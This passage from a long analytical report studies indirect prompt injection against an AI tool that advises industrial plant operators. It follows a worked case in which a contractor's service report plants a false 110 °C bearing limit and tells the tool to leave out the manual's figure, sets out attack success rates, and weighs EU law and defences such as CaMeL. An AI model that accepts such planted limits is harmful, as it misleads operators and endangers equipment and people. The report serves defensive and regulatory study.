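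The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) changed the definition of "safety component" because legislators found the old one unclear. A component now qualifies if it "fulfils a safety function", meaning that its provider intends it to prevent or reduce harm to people or property, or if its failure or malfunction "endangers the health and safety of persons or property". *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, by the German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, points out that the second test can capture systems that seem to have nothing to do with safety.

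The best argument that the Act covers the pump tool relies on those consequences. A tool that repeats an injected limit of 110 °C has malfunctioned, and the seized bearing is damaged property. The operator's role doesn't change this, because under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, human involvement "has no effect on the classification of the system". A vendor also can't avoid coverage by splitting the tool into one model that searches and another that answers, because the Commission would assess the combination as a single system.

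Some of the draft's examples support this argument. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a page of worked cases, lists as high-risk a system that detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions on critical functions, including shutdown procedures. A real-time translation tool for transport staff is also listed as high-risk, even though it controls nothing. The Act exempts some systems that do narrow or preparatory tasks, but the law firm Cuatrecasas notes that a system cannot count as preparatory if it produces a specific recommendation, as the pump tool did when it recommended keeping the pump running.

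The best argument against coverage is that the provider decides what a system is for. If the vendor sells the tool as an assistant for searching plant documents, its intended purpose is not to prevent accidents. Under the Omnibus, AI used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance is also not a safety component. The Commission's draft excludes a system that warns a grid control centre of likely outages, because it only adds to the operator's options and is one precaution among several. The draft even excludes a forecasting system whose errors could mislead people and affect grid stability, because the link to the harm is indirect. A wrong answer about one bearing seems even less directly linked to harm.

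These examples are hard to reconcile because the draft puts one system for detecting anomalies in grid data inside the high-risk category and a very similar one outside it. The difference seems to be that the high-risk system supports decisions such as shutdown, and the question at 02:30 was about such a decision.

The Commission's reasons for the exclusions also apply poorly to pump A. It excludes a maintenance tool for gas pipelines partly because separate safety systems remain in operation, but pump A has an alarm and no automatic shutdown. For the outage warning, the Commission argues that wrongly predicting an outage does not cause one. This argument does not cover the false all-clear that pump A's operator received.

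A tool sold for advice on shutdowns is probably a safety component, while a general document assistant probably is not, even if operators ask both the same questions. The new Article 6(1b) strengthens the case for coverage because it makes a system a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety, despite the exclusion for user assistance. But that paragraph doesn't mention property, so a vendor could still argue that equipment damage alone, such as a seized bearing, is not enough.

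*Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a summary of the draft by the Irish law firm McCann FitzGerald, explains that the company using the system must also be a "critical entity" for the system to count as high-risk. National governments assign this status under a separate directive, so the same tool could be high-risk at a large power station but not at a small one. A critical entity need not tell its vendor about its status, but it can demand high-risk compliance in its purchasing documents.

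Under Article 25, an owner can also take on the provider's duties by accident if it changes an AI system's purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk. If a plant's procedures required operators to consult a document assistant about shutdown limits, the owner might become responsible for the assistant's resistance to attack. The original vendor would have to help, for example by disclosing known failure modes, unless it had clearly specified that its product must not be turned into a high-risk system, as most vendors of general assistants presumably will.

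### Whether Article 15 reaches prompt injection

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties "to alter their use, outputs or performance" by exploiting vulnerabilities. Providers must also address attacks specific to AI where appropriate. The text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page names data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples, confidentiality attacks and model flaws.

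Prompt injection is not on the list, and the article limits data poisoning to training data, which did not include the March report. Adversarial examples, which Article 15 describes as "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", are a much closer match, because the sentence about 110 °C was such an input. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) discusses altered inputs in language processing as well as computer vision, which helps answer a vendor who could object that researchers usually mean something narrower, such as an image with slightly altered pixels. The list is also not exhaustive, and the general duty covers attempts to alter outputs. Article 15 therefore very probably covers indirect prompt injection if the tool is high-risk.

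Article 15 less clearly covers a forged table that contains a wrong limit but no instruction. The model would be reading the document correctly, so the provider could argue that the attacker exploited the plant's filing system rather than a vulnerability in the AI system. The word "unauthorised" causes a smaller problem, because the plant had authorised the contractor to write the report. But nobody had authorised the contractor to change the tool's answers, and that should matter more.

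Even where Article 15 applies, it requires only "appropriate" cybersecurity and sets no maximum attack success rate. A vendor whose model accepts a false limit in 45% of attacks, as Claude Sonnet did across the Purdue tasks, would not automatically breach it. Providers must state their system's accuracy in the instructions for use, but the article does not explicitly require them to measure it under attack, so an owner would have to ask for that figure separately.

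Article 14 of the Act, on human oversight, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can remain aware of automation bias. A vendor might try to satisfy this with an on-screen warning, but the students in the Berlin experiment followed a false diagnosis after such a warning.

### What the Omnibus postponed

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III, including those used in infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as lifts and medical devices. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that the Official Journal published the amendment on 24 July and it took effect three days later.

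Many existing tools may stay exempt for longer. A vendor that lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before the December 2027 date can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless, which may matter for publicly run water works. The Omnibus does not specify whether replacing the language model is a significant change. There is a strong argument that it should count, because it could alter the tool's resistance to injection more than any other update.

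The Omnibus moves AI in factory machines out of the AI Act's main requirements and requires the European Commission to write equivalent rules into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. A tool that reads service reports on the business network is unlikely to be part of a machine, so most factories' advisory tools will probably remain outside both sets of rules.

The AI Act does little to protect a tool that is not high-risk against injection. Vendors and owners must take measures to support their staff's knowledge of AI, but the Omnibus clarifies that they need not guarantee any particular level. An owner could sensibly meet this duty by teaching operators that a document can contain instructions to the tool, but could also meet it without mentioning injection.

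### The vendor's duties under the Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act applies to hardware and software products that connect to a device or network, whether or not they affect safety. It requires manufacturers to assess each product's security risks, design the product to address them, and fix vulnerabilities during a support period that normally lasts at least five years.

The requirement in Annex I closest to injection is that a product must protect the integrity of the data it stores or processes, and of commands, programs and configuration, against manipulation the user has not authorised. On a narrow reading, the pump tool met this requirement, because nobody altered the March report after the contractor sent it. But the tool also processes the report into an answer, and the injected sentence manipulated that answer without the operator's permission. This broader reading better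 fits the rule's purpose, though an assessor used to hashes and access controls may prefer the narrow one.

Manufacturers also may not sell products with known exploitable vulnerabilities. David C of the UK's NCSC argues that language models' general weakness to prompt injection may never be fully removed. If that weakness counted as a known exploitable vulnerability, vendors could hardly sell any tool that reads untrusted text. Regulators will more likely apply the requirement to particular flaws that a vendor can patch, such as EchoLeak. Vendors would then assess for themselves the risk from a tool's ordinary susceptibility to false limits.

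The Omnibus gives the Cyber Resilience Act a larger role by repeating that act's link to Article 15 in the AI Act. If a high-risk system meets the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements and its declaration of conformity covers the protection required by Article 15, it counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements. According to the Cyber Resilience Act's preamble, manufacturers of such systems should consider data poisoning and adversarial attacks in their risk assessments. A careless assessor could still treat these only as questions about training data and malformed files.

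Under the reporting duties, which already apply, a manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability in its product must send the authorities a first warning within 24 hours. If investigators found that someone had used a report containing injected instructions to deceive operators, the manufacturer might therefore have to notify the authorities, even though the American grid rules might not require the owner to do so.

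The Act does not cover a tool that a plant's engineers build for their own use, because nobody places it on the market. It also generally does not cover stand-alone cloud services, though this exclusion matters less for plants that keep their data on site.

### The owner's duties under NIS2

NIS2 places duties directly on owners. It mainly covers medium-sized and large organisations in listed sectors, including energy, drinking water, waste water and some manufacturing. EU countries had to put it into national law by October 2024, but several were late, and the details differ by country.

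Article 21 of NIS2 requires these companies to manage risks to the network and information systems they use in their operations or to provide their services. An advisory tool fits this description even if it sits at level 4, controls nothing and was built by the plant's own engineers. The arguments over scope that arise under the AI Act, IEC 62443 and NERC's rules therefore don't arise under NIS2.

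The requirements closest to injection cover supply-chain security and the security of systems the owner buys, develops and maintains. Owners have to consider the vulnerabilities of each direct supplier, including the contractor who overhauled pump A. In practice they may look only at the contractor's remote access and virus protection. The directive does not limit them to that, and a risk analysis would be incomplete if it left out how the contractor's documents can affect the tool.

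The directive leaves much to the owner's judgement, because it requires "appropriate and proportionate" measures and Article 21 does not mention AI. Certification against IEC 62443 can help an owner show that its measures are adequate, but it would not prove that anyone had tested the tool with a false bearing limit. A record of such a test and a list of who can write into the prompt would be better evidence.

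NIS2 also requires owners to report significant incidents, with a first warning within 24 hours. A shutdown caused by a false limit could qualify if it seriously disrupted the electricity supply or caused a large financial loss. The owner would have to report the disruption even before knowing its cause, so this duty, unlike the vendor's, does not depend on anyone recognising the attack. If the bearing wore out slowly and the owner replaced it during a planned outage, there would probably be nothing to report.

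### What ETSI's baseline requires

None of these laws explains how to test a language model against hostile documents. ETSI, the European standards body whose work CISA and its partners recommend as a starting point, comes closer with TS 104 223, a technical specification published in 2025 and based on a British code of practice. ETSI has since turned the specification into a European Standard, EN 304 223, which sets out 13 principles covering an AI system's life from design to disposal. The standard is voluntary.

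The baseline's introduction names indirect prompt injection, alongside data poisoning, as one of the risks that distinguish AI from ordinary software. The provisions that follow are more general. Developers and the organisations that run AI systems must assess threats, design the systems to withstand adversarial attacks and unexpected inputs, test them before release, and log what the systems and their users do. ETSI calls the organisation that runs the system the "system operator", which in a plant means the owner, not the person in the control room.

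The provision on checking and cleaning inputs applies when developers and system operators design the model and when they revise it in response to feedback or continued learning. The March report, like nearly all plant documents, arrived between those times. An owner should read the provision as covering every document that enters the index, but someone following the wording closely could check the archive only once.

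ETSI's principle on human responsibility is more useful in the pump case. Under it, developers should make outputs easy for people to assess, and technical measures must support human oversight wherever an organisation relies on that oversight to control a risk. One such measure would be to show the approved limit beside the tool's answer. This goes further than a general instruction to keep a person involved, because the vendor and owner must give that person a way to catch the error.

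The baseline applies to AI in every sector and sets no requirements specific to physical processes. For example, it does not cover how an operator should respond to doubtful advice while a bearing is heating up, or when a tool should fall back to the approved procedure. An owner could meet every provision and still have to write those rules.

EN 304 223 is also not the harmonised standard that providers need for the AI Act. A harmonised standard is one that the European Commission has requested and listed in the Official Journal. A provider that follows it gets a legal presumption of compliance. The European bodies CEN and CENELEC have been drafting one on AI cybersecurity, prEN 18282. In July 2026, the Omnibus still cited the late arrival of AI standards as a reason for postponing the high-risk rules. Until the Commission lists the finished standard, a provider has to justify its own reading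 of Article 15, including how often a false limit may get through. If the standard requires tests only for open commands, providers could gain the presumption with tools that still repeat false facts.

### Whether language models fit EU security law at all

Some doubt that better standards would be enough. Ludvigsen (2025), in *Large Language Models as a (Bad) Security Norm*, argues that inherent weaknesses of language models conflict with good security practice and EU legal obligations. He also finds that the models have trouble meeting basic traceability requirements. He thinks most of the weaknesses would be smaller in symbolic AI, which gives only the kinds of answers its programmers have provided for.

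He writes about using language models to design and deploy security systems, not to advise plant operators. He calls such models unfit for all but simple programming and cites studies of GitHub's Copilot from 2022 and 2023, which reveal little about the models a plant might buy today. His argument about inherent weaknesses is stronger because it does not depend on how well a model writes code. If a model treats instructions and documents as one sequence of text, it is hard for a vendor to promise that a service report cannot change the answer.

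These tools can still be legal despite their poor fit with the law. Article 15 requires appropriate resistance, the Cyber Resilience Act starts from a risk assessment, and NIS2 requires proportionate measures. All three allow an imperfect technology if the software and procedures around it keep the risk low enough, but this is hard to prove. An owner can log the full prompt and show that it contained the March report, but cannot tell from the log why the model followed that report instead of the manual.

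Symbolic AI would solve part of the pump problem. A program that looks up the bearing's limit in an approved register cannot be manipulated by text in a service report, because it doesn't process the reports. But it would return a false limit if someone had entered one in the register, and it could not find a similar fault that technicians had described in different words five years earlier. Ludvigsen's proposed remedies include placing secondary systems around the model and not using language models in some situations, which leaves room to combine symbolic programs with language models. GE Vernova's assistant already works partly this way, with fixed software that retrieves the control logic and a model that only explains it.

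## Designs that separate instructions from data

A developer can assume that a language model will sometimes obey instructions in a document, and build the surrounding software to limit the harm. GE Vernova's division of work between fixed software and a model partly does this. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., Google DeepMind, 2025) describes CaMeL, the best-known general design. CaMeL protects strongly against unauthorised actions but much less against a false shutdown limit, because it was not built to stop a model from telling an operator a wrong number.

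### How CaMeL works

Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, traces the underlying idea to his 2023 proposal for an assistant made of two language models. A privileged model makes the plan and can use tools, but sees only the user's request. A quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools. If the quarantined model summarises an email, the software stores the summary under a name. The privileged model can use that name to have the summary displayed, but never sees the text of the summary or the email.

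CaMeL's developers found a gap in this design. Suppose a user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The privileged model correctly plans to find the notes, extract the address and the document's name, fetch the document and send it. But the quarantined model extracts the address, and hostile text in the notes could make it return an attacker's address instead. The assistant would then send the document to the attacker, even though the plan hadn't changed.

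CaMeL closes this gap by tracking every value:

1. The privileged model reads the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted version of Python. The program contains every tool call that the assistant may make.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program step by step.
3. When a step needs information from untrusted text, the interpreter gives that text to the quarantined model, which returns a value of the type the program asked for, such as an email address.
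4. The interpreter tags each value with its provenance and with who may read it. A value computed from other values inherits their tags.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against a policy. The policy might always allow reading email, but allow sending it only to a trusted address. For an unknown address, the interpreter can ask the user to approve the message.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains that hostile text can affect which of the program's existing branches runs but cannot add a new one. None of the five steps requires a model to recognise an attack. Willison considers this the design's main strength, because a persistent attacker can keep trying until one attack gets past a detector that catches 99% of them.

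### Results on AgentDojo

AgentDojo is a benchmark that gives agents tasks in settings such as banking, travel and workplace chat, and plants attacks in the data they read. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reports that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens. No injection succeeded among the kinds CaMeL is meant to stop.

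An independent test found a loss much larger than seven percentage points. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, ran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, three times each. With the policy checks off, it completed 66.7% of them using GPT-5.2 and 70.8% using MiMo-v2.5. With the checks on, it completed 37.5% with either model. The sample is small, with margins of error of more than 20 points, and the tasks and models differ from those behind the 77%. A plausible cause of the drop is that some banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and then act on what it says, and a strict policy blocks an action that depends on an untrusted file.

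Most of the protection came from fixing the plan in advance. In 97 of the 144 combinations of banking task and attack, the attack needed a step that would never appear in a program written for the user's task. Even with the policy checks off, CaMeL with GPT-5.2 resisted 239 of the 240 attacks in the runs that finished. These results are weak evidence about the tool in the pump example, which has no payments to misdirect and only reads documents and answers questions.

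### What later work has questioned

A plant with several linked agents cannot rely on protecting each one separately. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three CaMeL agents: one read a database of job applicants, one sent messages, and one coordinated the other two. Hostile text in the database did not change the plans of the database agent or the coordinator. But the coordinator included a summary of the data in its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as its user's words and sent the applicants' details to an outside address. A plant would have the same problem if its advisory tool passed a summary of the March report to an agent that drafts work orders.

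Multi-CaMeL gives the agents a separate channel for data, so untrusted text never arrives as part of an instruction. On an extended version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with individually protected agents and 0.0% with the separate channel. Multi-CaMeL completed fewer tasks, but only modestly fewer with the most capable models.

Tracking provenance is also easy to get wrong. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's interpreter treats an untrusted value as trusted once the program inserts it into text. This flaw matters more for an advisory tool than for an agent, because the tool's answers consist almost entirely of values inserted into text. The researchers built an alternative with a machine-checked proof that its labels follow the data. A program can still mark an untrusted value as trusted, but only through an explicit step that a reviewer can find.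 Using GPT-5.2 with all checks on, the alternative completed 75% of the banking tasks.

CaMeL also assumes that the user's request is harmless. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), a critique from the viewpoint of large companies, objects that an attacker can trick a user into submitting hostile text. For example, an operator who pasted a contractor's email into the question box would send any hostile text in it directly to the privileged model.

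Narisetty and colleagues question the evidence for these defences because nearly all the headline results come from attacks that researchers fixed in advance. They tested Progent, a simpler system that checks each tool call against written rules, on Qwen2.5-7B, the most vulnerable model in the Purdue experiment. Progent reduced the rate of successful attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack designed with Progent in mind did no better, succeeding 2.6% of the time. The researchers call this one small data point. It is also uncertain how much Progent reduces task completion. Its developers reported a drop of about three percentage points, whereas *NOMOS* (2026) reports a drop of 16.7 points.

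### The harm that CaMeL leaves out

According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL's developers explicitly list text-only harms as a non-goal. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025), co-written by three of CaMeL's developers, gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to email today's schedule to his boss. Hostile text in a calendar entry cannot add a step to the plan, but it can change the body of the email however the attacker likes.

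The same limit applies to any design with a quarantined model. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) notes that an injection cannot add a tool call, but can still affect a run through the values the plan uses, including the quarantined model's answers. In an advisory tool, those answers are the output itself rather than a step toward another task, such as booking a flight.

Garby and colleagues' own system failed in only two of 1,296 attacked runs, both of this kind. The user had asked the agent to make a payment as a file instructed, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. By doing what the user asked, the agent carried out the attacker's request. Garby and colleagues point out that several independent systems fail on the same sort of case, and see this as a limit of tracking data rather than a fault in any one design.

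The operator of pump A is in much the same position as that user. If the power station's tool used CaMeL, the privileged model would receive only the question of how long the pump can keep running. It would write a program to get the temperature and trend from the historian, find documents about the pump, have the quarantined model extract the shutdown limit, calculate the remaining time and display the result. The search would find the manual and the March report. The quarantined model would read both, follow the contractor's sentence and return 110 degrees as the limit. The program would subtract the current temperature of 96 degrees, multiply the difference by five minutes per degree and display 70 minutes.

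Every step in this run was in the plan. The attacker wanted only to change what the operator read, and an ordinary policy would not stop the tool from showing a number to the person who asked for it. CaMeL would have helped if the sentence had told the tool to open unrelated files or email the pump's records to someone, and it would have helped even more if the tool had been able to change the alarm limit in the controller.

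Using a smaller, cheaper model to read untrusted text could make the answer less reliable. CaMeL's developers suggest doing so because extracting a value is easier than writing a program. The smaller model can also run on site, so that the company hosting the privileged model sees only the user's question, which would suit plants that restrict what data leaves the site. But small open-weight models were the easiest to deceive in the Purdue experiment, so the plant would be using its weakest model for the one step that determines whether the limit is right.

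### Adapting the design for advice

Two changes would make CaMeL more useful to the operator. The simpler one is to give each document to a separate copy of the quarantined model. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe this pattern for product reviews and job applications, where it prevents one hostile document from affecting how the tool reads the others. For pump A, the copy reading the manual would return 95 and the copy reading the March report would return 110. The contractor's instruction to leave out the older figure would have no effect, because the copy reading it would not have access to the manual. Ordinary software could then compare the two numbers and show the operator that they conflict. The comparison works only if the search retrieves the right page of the manual.

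The other change is to treat displaying a shutdown limit as an action that needs permission. The interpreter already records where each value came from, so a policy could require that any limit shown to an operator come from an approved procedure. The figure of 110 would fail this check, and the tool could display the procedure instead. An interpreter with reliable tags can enforce this policy, which a firewall cannot.

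Tagging data by source works well for a single number but poorly for a paragraph of advice. If the quarantined model writes five sentences based on the manual, three service reports and a shift note, all five have to carry the tag of the least trusted source. A strict policy would then block nearly every useful answer, and a loose one would let a false limit through. Developers can avoid some of this problem by keeping critical figures as separate values and letting the model write only the text around them. The operator would have to know that the software had checked the figures but not the text.

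Asking the operator to approve each doubtful value is a poor substitute. Willison warns that people who see frequent approval requests start approving everything, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues mention tired or overloaded reviewers. At 02:30, an operator would probably be quick to approve a figure from a contractor's report, since the report looks genuine and the figure is convenient.

### Marking text, ranking instructions and filtering

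Developers can take simpler measures without changing the tool's design. One is spotlighting, which means marking retrieved text or encoding it so that it looks different from the instructions around it. Another is repeating the user's question after the retrieved text. Peters-Gill and colleagues report that CaMeL was substantially more secure than either technique on AgentDojo. Ye and colleagues' finding that writing style outweighs role markers may explain the difference. Even if marking leads the model to treat the March report as data, the model can still rely on a false limit in that report.

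Model makers also train their models to rank instructions by source, with retrieved text lowest. The effectiveness of this training varies widely between models. In benchmark results that Narisetty and colleagues cite, known attacks scored 0.68 and 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1 against GPT-4o mini, despite this training. Against Claude Opus 4.5, attacks in coding tasks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt and 63.0% with a hundred. The 2.0% within 15 attempts for Claude Opus 5 suggests that training has improved since, although the tests differed. But ranking only helps when the hostile text gives an order. A line that corrects the limit to 110 °C doesn't give an order, which fits the much higher success rate of falsification in the Purdue experiment.

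A filter inspects text before the model reads it. Some filters only flag a suspected attack, while others edit the text. DataFilter, for example, uses a separately trained model to compare a document with the user's request and remove hostile instructions while keeping the rest. Results on familiar benchmarks can be misleading for filters too. Narisetty and colleagues report that a detector called Attention Tracker separated attacks from harmless text perfectly on standard tests but missed 69% of attacks on another test.

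Filters are weakest against false facts. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI tools that write research reports, cites a study in which existing defences, including content classifiers, caught none of the attacks that worked through meaning. One attack in the survey needed only 13 words and no instruction. Filters in a plant can also remove too much. The manual's line telling the operator to stop the pump at 95 °C is an instruction, and if a filter deleted it, only the false limit would remain.

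Attackers who adapt to the defence they face have defeated many published filters and trained defences. Both are still worth having because they stop careless attacks and cost little, but an owner should not rely on either to protect a shutdown limit.

### Fixed output formats

Developers can also restrict the model's output to, for example, a number, a yes or no, or a choice from a list. This leaves an attacker little room to pass instructions to another model or write persuasive advice. However, the restriction limits only the form of the answer, so an attacker could still make the model return a wrong value, such as 110 instead of 95.

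*Poisoning the Watchtower* measured how prompt injection affects AI summaries of security logs. Against a basic defence, one kind of injection distorted the summary in 96% of trials. Restricting the output lowered the rate only to 38%, because the hostile text had already changed the model's reading of the log, and the model then picked a reassuring template. Under the basic defence, nearly all the distorted summaries left the attack out, played it down or concluded that nobody needed to act, rather than calling it harmless outright. Software that searched for an explicit all-clear would have missed them.

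The output format in the Purdue experiment prohibited extra fields. Watson and colleagues think this probably made it harder for attackers to break the format, but attempts to do so still succeeded in 61% to 71% of trials, depending on the task. The format can prevent noncompliant output only if software rejects any answer that breaks it.

A format designed for the pump could show the operator when a document has been left out, which a free-text answer does not. It could require a figure from each document, along with the document's name and date, and include a field for any disagreement between the documents. If the manual's field were empty, the operator would know that the answer came only from the service report.

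### Comparison with a second source

Watson and colleagues conclude that tools generating industrial documents probably need to check several sources of truth against each other. They did not test this, so there is no figure for how many false limits it would catch. The case for it is still stronger than for the other simple measures because it does not depend on how the attacker phrases the claim. A program that compares the tool's answer with an approved limit of 95 °C will reject 110 °C whether it came from an injected instruction, a forged table or a typing error. Taukoor and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about commands to controllers, which a text filter cannot judge because it lacks the necessary rules and readings.

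The second source has to be independent of the first. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) describes a defence for agents that operate a computer, in which one model reads the code of a web page and another reads a screenshot of it. Two of the attacks in the paper got past such checks. Both models were reading the same page, so their agreement was weak evidence that the page was trustworthy. Likewise, a second language model that reads the March report can confirm that the report gives a figure of 110 °C, but not whether the figure is correct.

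Source links are a weaker form of cross-checking. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that quoted passages help a reader verify what a tool claims but may not reveal what it has left out. In the pump example, the link leads to the service report, not the manual.

### What the plant has to supply

All of these measures require more than software. Some require staff to know which of the plant's documents are authoritative, but few archives record this.

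| Measure | Effect on the March report | What the plant needs |
|---|---|---|
| Marking untrusted text | The model may give the report less weight | A provenance label on every passage in the index |
| Ranking instructions | The model may ignore the order to omit the manual's figure, but still accept 110 °C | Test results for the chosen model on the plant's own kinds of document |
| Input filter | It may remove the sentence addressed to AI systems, but would probably keep a plain correction | Someone to review what the filter removes |
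| Fixed output format | The answer shows a figure and source for each document | A template for each kind of question |
| CaMeL with a policy on limits | The tool refuses to show 110 °C as a limit | Provenance labels, and a list of documents that may set limits |
| Comparison with a second source | The software finds the conflict with 95 °C | An authoritative record, and a named owner for each entry |

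Provenance labels have to be right from the start, because every later check relies on them. Narisetty and colleagues call the assignment of labels under-specified, and report that in Microsoft's FIDES, a deployed system, data with a forgotten label is treated as trusted. A plant should treat such data as untrusted. It also needs labels that distinguish documents by author and purpose. If the archive labels everything inside it as internal, the March report gets the same status as the manual as soon as the planner files it. Similarly, if a technician types the contractor's figure into a shift note, the note's label will name the technician but not the contractor.

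Naming an owner for each document can correct this, provided that person or post has authority over the content. For the bearing limit, the owner would be the engineer responsible for the pumps, not the planner who files reports. The owner would decide whether a contractor's correction is valid, enter it in the authoritative record and withdraw the old figure. Someone has to have that duty before the alarm, because the engineer will probably be asleep when it sounds at 02:30.

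The plant therefore also has to decide in advance what the tool does when sources disagree. The tool should use the authoritative record, even when another document gives a more cautious figure, and send the conflict to the engineer. Always using the lower temperature limit would have saved pump A, but it would also let an attacker shut down a healthy pump by planting a limit of 65 °C.

Many facts that affect maintenance have no authoritative record. A plant can list a few hundred shutdown limits, but it is unlikely to keep an approved entry for every part a contractor reports replacing. To check a contractor's claim that pump A has a new bearing, the software would need a record from someone else, because the contractor would probably repeat the claim on the invoice. If the plant supplies its own spare parts, the storeroom's record of a bearing issued that week would be better evidence.

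## Checking proposed actions against the state of the plant

The second source can be a measurement from the plant instead of a document. The controller already measures the temperature of pump A's bearing, and a contractor cannot change that reading by writing a report. Two works from 2026 judge an AI tool's advice by the action it recommends and the state of the plant at that moment. One sets out a series of tests for such an action, and the other argues that a checker without the plant's readings is bound to make mistakes, however good its language model.

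### How ADMITBench judges an action

*ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model can diagnose a fault correctly and still recommend something dangerous. The framework, which the company Refiant and Imperial College London published in August, therefore reports on the diagnosis and the action separately.

The tool's response first has to be converted into an action record, a form whose fixed fields include the proposed action, the diagnosis, the evidence and its sources, the checks already done, the tool's authority, its confidence, and whether the action can be reversed. Software then tests the record against a plant profile, which describes the equipment, hazards, procedures and permissions. The first five tests don't use a language model to judge the record, so the same record and profile always produce the same verdict.

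The right-hand column shows the seven tests applied to the advice that the operator of pump A received, using an invented profile for the power station.

| Test | Question | Advice to keep pump A running at 96 °C |
|---|---|---|
| Record integrity | Is the form complete, and does it fit the profile? | Passes if the tool fills in every field |
| Evidence and state | Is the evidence valid, current and consistent with the plant's state? | Fails if the profile accepts shutdown limits only from the approved procedure |
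| Understanding of the hazard | Does the record address the danger that matters here? | May pass, because the answer discusses the bearing temperature |
| Admissibility | Do authority, procedure and preconditions allow the action? | Fails, because the procedure says to stop at 95 °C |
| Physical consequence | Does the plant stay within safe limits for a set period? | Fails, because the bearing is already past its limit |
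| Usefulness | Which of the acceptable actions is best? | Not ranked |
| Traceability | Can a reviewer reconstruct the verdict? | The record names the March report as the source of 110 °C |

The first five tests are non-compensatory, meaning a high score on one cannot make up for failing another. Only a record that passes all five gets an overall score, in which evidence counts for 15%, hazard 15%, admissibility 20%, consequence 30% and usefulness 20%. Suppose the pump advice scored zero on consequence and full marks on everything else. ADMITBench would give it no overall score and leave it out of the ranking, whereas an ordinary weighted average would give it 0.70, perhaps more than a safe but clumsy alternative.

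Misra and colleagues treat the model's rationale as useful for review but don't let it override a failed test. This rule suits injection well, because an attacker who controls the model's prose can make the reasoning as persuasive as they like. They also let a tool's authority shrink during an emergency, but never let it grow because the model claims it needs to do more. Asking for verification, holding, or passing the decision to someone else can all be correct actions.

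The first release has two plant profiles, one for a cooled chemical reactor and one for a distillation column. The column profile includes a case where the tool lacks the authority to act and must escalate. The white paper reports no model results and lists tests of leading and open-weight models as future work.

Misra and colleagues acknowledge several limits. The same project wrote both profiles, so they provide little evidence of whether the method would work at other plants. The evaluation has no separate set of unseen or adversarial cases. A profile with a missing procedure or a wrong limit can produce a misleading verdict, and passing the tests does not certify that a tool is safe. The framework also measures only part of how operators respond to advice, so operator response needs separate studies.

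### Why text alone is not enough

ADMITBench gives the checker the plant's state. Taukoor and colleagues explain that a checker needs it because the correct verdict on a command can depend on that state. Besides sorting commands by the evidence needed to judge them, they paired each of 15 commands with two plant states that required different verdicts. For example, "Switch the heater on" is acceptable when a mixing tank is at 40 °C but not at 92 °C.

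The argument also applies to advice. Suppose the tool displays "Pump A can keep running; check again in ten minutes" on two different nights, and the bearing's temperature limit is 95 °C on both. On the first night the bearing is steady at 72 °C, so a checker should allow the advice. On the second it is at 96 °C and rising, so the checker should reject it.

The checker should allow the sentence on the first night and reject it on the second. If the sentence is its only input, that input is the same on both nights, so any fixed verdict is wrong on one of them. A checker that allows the sentence at random with probability *q* is right with probability *q* on the first night and 1 − *q* on the second, so it also averages exactly one correct verdict out of two. Adding the 95 °C limit to the input doesn't help, because the temperature is still missing. With both the limit and the temperature,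 a single comparison gives the right verdict on both nights.

An ordinary accuracy score can hide this failure. If the tool displayed the sentence 100 times in a year, and the bearing was too hot two of those times, a checker that always allowed the sentence would be right 98% of the time but miss both emergencies. Taukoor and colleagues therefore give credit for a pair only if both verdicts are correct.

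They tested four open-weight models, first with the command alone, then with the equipment's rules added, and finally with the state added as well.

| Model | Pairs correct out of 15, command only | With rules | With rules and state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0 | 0 | 13 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 1 | 1 | 11 |

The few successes without the plant's state came from models that gave different answers to identical prompts. When given only the command, Mistral 7B allowed every command and Mistral Small 24B rejected every one. They scored 34% and 66% on the full set of 50 cases only because 33 of the cases were unsafe.

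The results in the last column are a reason not to use a language model for the final check, even with the right information. Llama 3.1 8B still rejected 94% of the cases when given the plant's state. A simple program that applied the rules got all 15 pairs right, but the same rules had defined the correct answers, so this confirms only that the information was sufficient.

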